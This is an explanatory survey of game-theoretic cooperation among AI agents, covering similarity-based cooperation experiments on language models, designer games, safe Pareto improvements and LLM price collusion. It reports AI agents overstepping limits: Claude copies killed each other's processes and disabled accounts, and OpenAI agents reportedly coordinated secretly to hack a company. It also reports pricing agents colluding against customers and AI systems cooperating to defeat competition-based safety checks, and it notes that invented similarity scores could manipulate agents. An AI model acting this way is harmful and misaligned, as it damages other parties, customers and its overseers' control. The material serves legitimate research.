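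Suppose both agents start out 10% confident that the other is a copy, so the odds are 1 to 9. A copy is certain to make the same move, while a stranger is assumed to have a 50% chance of doing so. Each round in which their moves match therefore doubles the odds, even if both defect. After four rounds of mutual defection, the odds are 16 to 9, a probability of 64%, and both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. A defector could exploit either agent only once, because the first mismatch would show that the other agent is not a copy.

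The outcome depends on the agents' initial beliefs. If they thought that one stranger in five always defects, a long run of mutual defection would be weaker evidence that they are copies. The odds that they are copies could then never rise above 5 to 9, and both would defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for taking the copy hypothesis seriously from the start, because a universe with two copies of an agent takes only about half as much information to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is a reason to favour copies when nothing else is known, but real agents will often know something about who built the other agent and why, and that should count for more.

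### Embedded equilibrium and its idealisations

Meulemans and colleagues define two equilibrium concepts for these agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy has the highest conditional expected payoff according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict the course of play. The agents may still disagree about what would follow from actions that none of them takes. In an embedded equilibrium, they must assess such actions using the same distribution over possible universes.

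In the running dilemma, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium if the shared distribution makes the players' choices match, because an agent that defected would then expect 1 instead of 2. If the distribution makes their choices independent, an agent that defected would expect 3, and only mutual defection is an embedded equilibrium. Whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium therefore depends on the distribution, much as it depends on b for the similarity equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for some distribution that makes the players' choices independent.

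The main theorem concerns repeated games in which the agents see each other's actions. Embedded agents get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth and give every possible history a positive probability. If all the agents also start with the same beliefs, their play approaches that of an embedded equilibrium.

These assumptions are strong, since the agents must plan perfectly over an infinite future and their hypotheses must include universes that contain agents like themselves. To construct these hypotheses, Meulemans and colleagues use either a reflective oracle or a similar new device, the reflective universal inductor. They base their agents on EDT, partly because today's predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent causal interventions. They leave out functional decision theory because they consider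 it hard to formalise for sequences of choices.

The result also rules out almost nothing outside repeated games. If agents are unsure what rewards their actions would bring, any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. An agent convinced that any change of behaviour would be disastrous never tries one, so it never finds out that it is wrong. Ordinary Bayesian agents have the same problem. The researchers suggest more active exploration as a remedy.

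### How language models respond to a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models reason in this way. They had nine models play the running dilemma once, and told them to maximise their own points and that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to theirs. They defined similarity in the prompt as how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem, and told the models that the other agent also saw the similarity score. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and collected ten answers per model at each value.

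| Model | Response to the similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most at a score of 80%, in 70% of answers, and stopped cooperating at higher scores |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defected |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both actions at every score, and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose |

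When the prompt did not mention similarity, all the models except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

The six models that responded steadily seem to have cooperated out of self-interest. Across the models and games that the researchers analysed, reasoning about the model's own payoff was common at every score, while concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more frequent as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning. But even at 100%, GPT-5.4 mini reasoned that both players would see that defection is dominant and would therefore defect, which is close to Binmore's objection to the argument from copies.

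To decide what to do with a score of 60%, a model also has to guess how the other agent acts when it does not decide the same way. If the other agent then defects, cooperating is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and defecting is worth 1. If it does the opposite of what the model does, cooperating is still worth 1.2, but defecting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. Most of the models assumed that the other agent would defect, which gives a threshold of 1/2 for cooperating. A few answers assumed the opposite action, which gives 3/4.

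The similarity equilibrium predicts several of the results quite well. When the researchers had Gemini reason for longer, it switched sharply from defection to cooperation at a score of about 50%. When cooperation gave the other player 5 or 10 points, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once scores reached 10% to 30%, near the predicted thresholds of 20% and 10% respectively.

But it does less well in the three-player public goods game, where the predicted threshold is again 50%. Gemini often contributed at 60% similarity and above, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed in more than 42% of answers, and Claude stopped contributing altogether. The answers also changed when the researchers described how different the agents were instead of how similar, such as "10% different" instead of "90% similar". With that wording, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only at 0%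 different.

### Where the similarity comes from

A similarity score is a good reason to cooperate only if it measures how the other agent's choice in this game varies with one's own. Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from one of ten tests, including moral dilemmas, a personality questionnaire, career interests and the game itself. Which test they named made little difference to the models' choices, except that Claude now cooperated more steadily as the score rose.

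Two of the ten tests produced random scores. An outside process tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, and the score was the share of results that matched. Gemini and Claude cooperated based on these scores too. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored them but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when they were told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

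The researchers then calculated real similarity scores for five of the models on four tests and had the models play each other. They obtained scores both by counting matching answers and by asking each model to judge how similar the other was, based on the other's answers and reasoning. The table gives the resulting cooperation rates, which follow from the average payoffs.

| Test behind the score | Cooperation with scores from matching answers | Cooperation with scores from the models' own judgement |
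|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 73% | 73% |
| Personality questionnaire | 71% | 63% |
| Newcomb-like problems | 43% | 55% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions | 2% | 62% |

In the last row, the models almost always defected when the similarity score was based on their exam answers, which were very different. When they judged each other's similarity themselves, they found each other much more alike and mostly cooperated. The models were the same in both cases, so at least one of the two scores was a poor guide to how the other model would play.

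The other scores were also misleading in some pairings. Apart from the exam scores based on matching answers, every score was between 62% and 99%. GPT-5.4 mini, one of the five models, had defected at every score in the earlier test, so a model that cooperated with it because of a high score would probably have got 0. Kundu and colleagues warn that a score without a sound basis may be only "a persuasive label", and that people could use invented scores to manipulate agents.

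Comparing models' internal representations may be more informative. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, a 2026 conference paper, did this for 276 pairs of language models across eight games. Pairs with more similar representations cooperated significantly more but produced less novel work. This suggests that internal similarity is related to behaviour. However, two models that both usually cooperate may do so for separate reasons, in which case their cooperation would not show that one would defect if the other did.

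Agents could also judge similarity from experience. In Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, agents built on foundation models planned their moves in simple social dilemmas and consistently settled into stable cooperation. The researchers explain this by similarity inference, in which an agent sees that its partner behaves as it does and so treats its own decision to cooperate as a sign that the partner will cooperate too. According to Kundu and colleagues, the language-model agents saw either the full history of their games with each other or a record of how both had played against the same third parties. The second design tests this explanation better, because agents that have not yet met have nothing to retaliate for.

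Even a long record of past games can leave b undetermined. If two agents have cooperated in every game so far, the record fits both b = 1, where a defection by one would go with a defection by the other, and b = 0 equally well. Only games in which the agents' choices varied can distinguish the two values, and an agent built to exploit others could match its partner in those games and then defect when the stakes are high.

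## The choice of a decision rule as a game between designers

A designer who builds an agent that wins trust in order to exploit it is making a move in a larger game. The players are designers, their strategies are the decision rules they give their agents, and their payoffs are what the agents earn for them. The designers are in equilibrium if none of them would gain by changing only their own agent's rule. The program game is the special case in which the agents can read each other's code.

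Designers can play this game well only if they can predict how their agents will treat each other. Critch and colleagues doubt that designers can do this when the agents reason about each other's code. Two CUPODs defect against each other, and a designer who expects them to cooperate cannot work out a best response, so it makes little sense to model such designers as in equilibrium. With simpler agents, the designers' payoffs are easy to calculate.

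### A defector among cooperators

If every agent in the running dilemma cooperates with everyone, each designer gets 2, and a designer who switches to a defector gets 3. So universal cooperation is not an equilibrium between designers either, unless agents tend to meet their own kind.

Suppose a share x of the agents cooperate and the rest defect. With probability r, an agent meets one of its own kind, and otherwise it meets an agent drawn at random. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, while a defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − r)x. The expected payoffs are

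`cooperator: 2r + 2(1 − r)x`

`defector: 1 + 2(1 − r)x`

The difference is 2r − 1 for every value of x, so defectors stop gaining when r reaches 1/2. The table gives the payoffs when 80% of the agents cooperate.

| r | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.75 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

An EDT agent has the same threshold for similarity. Above the threshold, cooperators here do well because they meet each other often enough, even though no agent reasons about similarity.

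A large company's agents often meet each other even when agents are paired at random. Suppose one company supplies a share s of all agents, and everyone else's agents cooperate. If the company switches all its agents from cooperation to defection, its average payoff changes from 2 to 3 − 2s, because its agents now also defect against each other. The switch raises its average payoff only if s is below 1/2.

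The company can raise its average payoff further, to 3 − s, with agents that cooperate with their own copies and defect against everyone else. EDT agents that recognise their copies and see no similarity to other agents would behave this way. If all companies field such agents, a company with a third of the market gets only 1.33. The companies can therefore still face a dilemma with one another even when each company's agents cooperate with their own copies.

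### Imitating the signs of similarity

Agents can seek out their own kind only if they can recognize it by some sign, such as a maker's label or a similarity score. A designer could build a mimic, an agent that shows the cooperators' sign and then defects. If other agents can't tell the two apart, a mimic meets cooperators as often as a cooperator does, so it earns exactly 1 more than a cooperator, however high r is.

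With r at 0.75 and 80% of agents cooperating, cooperators earn 1.9 and the first mimic earns 2.9, so designers have a reason to switch to mimics. When half the agents with the sign are mimics, cooperators earn 0.95, less than the 1.2 that undisguised defectors earn.

An imperfect disguise can be enough. If it works with probability f, and an agent whose disguise fails ends up among the defectors, the first mimics do worse than cooperators only if

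`r(1 − f) > 1/2`

When r is 0.75, mimicry leaves the mimic worse off only if the disguise fails more than two-thirds of the time. Even when r is 1, a mimic breaks even with a disguise that works half the time. A perfect disguise stops being worthwhile only if producing it subtracts more than 1 from the mimic's payoff.

The sign must therefore be something a defector cannot easily copy, such as verified code for the part of the agent that makes the choice. A defector could easily exploit the language models that cooperated because of randomly generated similarity scores.

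### Unyielding agents in the game of Chicken

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a designer gains nothing by announcing that an agent will always defect. Chicken is named after a dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. In that game, a designer can gain a lot by announcing that an agent will never swerve.

The two cars at the junction were playing Chicken. Each gets 6 if both yield and 0 if neither does; if only one yields, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. Suppose a designer can build either an adaptive car, which plays a best response to what it expects, or an unyielding one, which always pushes through and is known to do so. An adaptive car yields to an unyielding one. Two adaptive cars without a traffic signal play the mixed equilibrium, which gives each an expected payoff of about 4.67.

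| First designer's car | Second designer's car | Payoffs (first, second) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Adaptive | 4.67, 4.67 |
| Unyielding | Adaptive | 7, 2 |
| Adaptive | Unyielding | 2, 7 |
| Unyielding | Unyielding | 0, 0 |

The designers are now playing Chicken themselves. A designer who expects an adaptive opponent does best by building an unyielding car, because the adaptive car's skill at predicting others makes it exploitable. If many designers choose independently, neither type has an advantage when about 54% of cars are unyielding. Cars then collide in 31% of encounters, compared with 11% if all cars are adaptive, and the average payoff falls to 3.23. Every designer would be better off if nobody could build an unyielding car.

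A designer might instead build a car that refuses to yield to any car whose designer made it unyielding for profit, much as an FDT agent refuses to pay a blackmailer. Whenever the refusing car meets such an opponent, it gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get by yielding. It gains only if other designers foresee the refusal and build fewer unyielding cars.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a similar conflict between software agents. The researchers told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they killed each other's processes and disabled each other's accounts.

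With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, a newer model, 98% of runs ended in a truce. The agents were instructed to reach one goal, with no mention of when to give way. This made the older models act much like agents built never to yield, though nobody had intended that.

### Cooperative agents that expect different shares

Two agents can both gain from a deal and still fail to make one because they disagree about how to divide the gains. Suppose two delivery companies can earn 10 by sharing a route and nothing otherwise. One company's agent insists on an equal split. The other company has the larger fleet, and its agent insists that the company with the larger fleet should get 6. The agents demand 5 and 6, which add up to more than 10, so they make no deal.

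Each agent would always reach a deal with a copy of itself, since both copies would apply the same rule. A designer who tested an agent only against its copies would therefore find nothing wrong.

The agent that wants an equal split could sometimes give in. If it accepts 4 with a probability just below 5/6, the other company expects slightly less from insisting on 6 than the 5 it would get from an equal split, but most deals still go through.

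### Safe Pareto improvements

Designers may also be able to reduce the harm from disagreements without settling who should win them. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers owners who let agents play a game for them and trust the agents to play it well. By default, each owner tells their agent to play the original game as well as it can. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to these instructions that makes the outcome at least as good for every owner, and in some cases better, however the agents would have played by default. The owners may tell the agents to consider only some of their strategies and to value outcomes differently than the owners do.

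In the junction example, suppose the owners fit adaptive cars with a brake that works only if both cars have it and both push through. A clash then delays the cars instead of causing a crash, and is worth 1 to each owner instead of 0. The owners also program the cars to choose as if a clash were still worth 0.

The cars then face the same numbers as before, so they should choose as they did before. Nothing changes if one would have yielded and the other pushed through, but both owners are better off if both would have pushed through. In the mixed equilibrium, cars clash in one encounter out of nine, so the average payoff rises from 4.67 to 4.78.

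The false value of a clash is essential. If the cars used the true value, 1, they would push through more often. In the new mixed equilibrium, each would yield only half the time, and the average payoff would be 4, lower than it would be without the brake.

However, each owner has an incentive to tell its own car the truth. If the other car still yields two-thirds of the time, a car that knows the true value does best to push through every time, which gives its owner 5 and the other owner 1.67. If both owners tell their cars the truth, each gets 4. The payoffs of 5, 4.78, 4 and 1.67 are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the instructions help only if the owners can commit to them.

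Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can verify after the game. They find that deciding whether a safe improvement exists is easy in some settings and computationally hard in others. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, apply safe improvements to agents that have probabilistic beliefs about each other and play through programs.

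The great advantage of this approach over choosing an equilibrium for the agents is that nobody has to predict which one they will play. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) compare games by making assumptions about how their outcomes correspond. But the approach only partly addresses conflict, because the brake does not make clashes any rarer and an unyielding car would still get 7 against an adaptive one.

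### When cooperation is unwanted

So far, cooperation has been good because only the players' payoffs counted. In the running example, each act of cooperation adds 1 to the players' total payoff. If it also reduces outsiders' total payoff by more than 1, the combined payoff of players and outsiders is higher when the players defect.

In the standard example of cooperation that harms outsiders, sellers cooperate to keep prices high and customers pay more. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that some approaches to AI safety depend on competition between AI systems, so cooperation between those systems could make those approaches fail. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives a more direct example, in which a group of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company.

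The methods that help agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma can also help sellers keep prices high. If two copies of an EDT agent set prices for rival shops, each would treat its own high price as evidence that the other will charge one too. They could charge the monopoly price from the first day, without an agreement or threat of retaliation. Antitrust law typically targets explicit agreements, so it might not apply.

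Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a way for a regulator to deter a harmful trading strategy that is hard to detect in real markets. The regulator runs copies of the trading agents in simulated markets and fines the owner of any agent whose copy uses the strategy. If an agent thinks it has a 10% chance of being in a simulation, and the strategy earns 1 in the real market, a fine above 9 is enough to deter it. This works only if the agent cannot tell a simulated market from the real one.

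### Pricing agents before language models

Before anyone used language models to set prices, economists had shown that simple learning programs can keep prices high. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two sellers used Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how much each action will earn in the long run. The programs could not communicate and had no prior information about the market. Each took only the previous period's prices as input.

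The programs ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit sellers would make by moving from competition to monopoly. When one cut its price, the other temporarily punished it, and both then gradually returned to the old price. Programs that had no memory or gave little weight to future profits priced almost competitively, as the theory of repeated games predicts. In one typical setting, about half the sessions ended with both programs playing best responses to each other, so a failure to learn does not fully explain the high prices.

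The programs that Calvano and colleagues studied learned very slowly, taking 850,000 periods on average to settle in a middle setting, which made it doubtful that real sellers would use them. The researchers took the programs' learning settings as given but noted that firms could choose them strategically, which would make the firms players in a game between designers.

### Pricing agents built on language models

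Language models do not need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put them in the same kind of market for 300 periods and told them only to maximise long-run profit. Pairs of GPT-4 agents soon charged well above the competitive price. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly.

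The wording of the instructions also affected prices. Agents that were reminded that a lower price usually increases sales charged less than agents that were reminded to protect their profits. When one agent of each kind competed, the one with the lower price earned more. But an owner would not necessarily gain by switching from the profit reminder to the sales reminder, because the profit-minded agent also charged less against this rival than it would have against its own kind. Nash's test compares the owner's profit before and after the switch, not the profits of the two rivals.

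Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four companies with little or no reasoning. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude captured 79% of the possible gain from collusion, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT captured none, because its prices drifted above the monopoly level. In mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less. Gemini's high prices benefited the other sellers, much as a lone cooperator benefits others in a social dilemma. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new price cut only about one time in five.

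Collusion also depends on the number of sellers and how alike they are. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran markets with agents based on DeepSeek-R1 and varied how far ahead they instructed the agents to look.

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
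| Two patient agents, one based on a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between sellers do not always protect customers. The two models of unequal size colluded almost as well as the equal pair, with the larger model setting the price and the smaller one following.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports that the way a seller sets up a model can matter more than the model. In the paper's main market, the cheapest seller takes all the customers. Customers kept 15% of the total gains from trade when agents saw every past price and chose a new one each period, but 95% when agents saw only summaries of their own results and updated their prices every 25 periods.

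These experiments also indicate why a seller might adopt such an agent. Against four standard learning programs, the agents that updated every 25 periods earned 71% to 72% of the industry's profit by adapting faster and undercutting. But if both sellers adopt them for this reason, prices fall almost to cost, and the sellers together keep just 5% of the gains while customers receive most of the benefit.

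Anthropic tested groups of three to eight agents that each tried to maximise their own profit and paid the same wholesale price. With a private channel, the agents began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The agreements are clear evidence of collusion, but the matching prices are weaker evidence because sellers with the same costs can also reach the same price by competing.

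It is uncertain whether instructions can prevent this. Keppo and colleagues found that a GPT-5-mini agent responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. Lee cites another experiment, in which firms chose quantities instead of prices. There, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

### Whether the Prisoner's Dilemma is a good model

Some researchers who study cooperation between AI agents object that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor model of real interactions. Real agents have more than two options, can often talk, and may not know the payoffs or who the other players are. The game is also famous, so it probably appears many times in language models' training data, and the models may behave differently if they recognise a test. A model may also cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its goal, in which case a more capable successor might defect.

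The experiments give this objection considerable support. In Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which ruined their payoffs. In its pricing game, communicating agents colluded almost at once. Anyone who had seen only the first result would have expected them to compete. Bichler and colleagues roughly halved how far prices rose above the competitive level by hiding the rival's price or summarising the history, neither of which changes the payoffs.

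A defender of the dilemma can reply that it describes an incentive, not a whole interaction, and that this incentive exists in realistic markets. In Lee's market, each of four sellers earns 0.20 at the monopoly price and 0.08 under competition. If one seller alone cuts its price, it can earn 0.34, leaving the others with 0.08 each. The agents never saw these figures or the name of the game, but any of them could gain in the short run by undercutting the rest.

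The critics propose measuring separate properties of agents, such as whether they keep commitments or can tell whom to trust, and studying how each property affects groups. Small games are still useful for this because researchers can change one property and hold the rest constant. A low defection rate in such a game is weak evidence that an agent is safe to deploy, but researchers can learn what its cooperation depends on by seeing how the rate changes when the agent gets a longer memory or a new partner.
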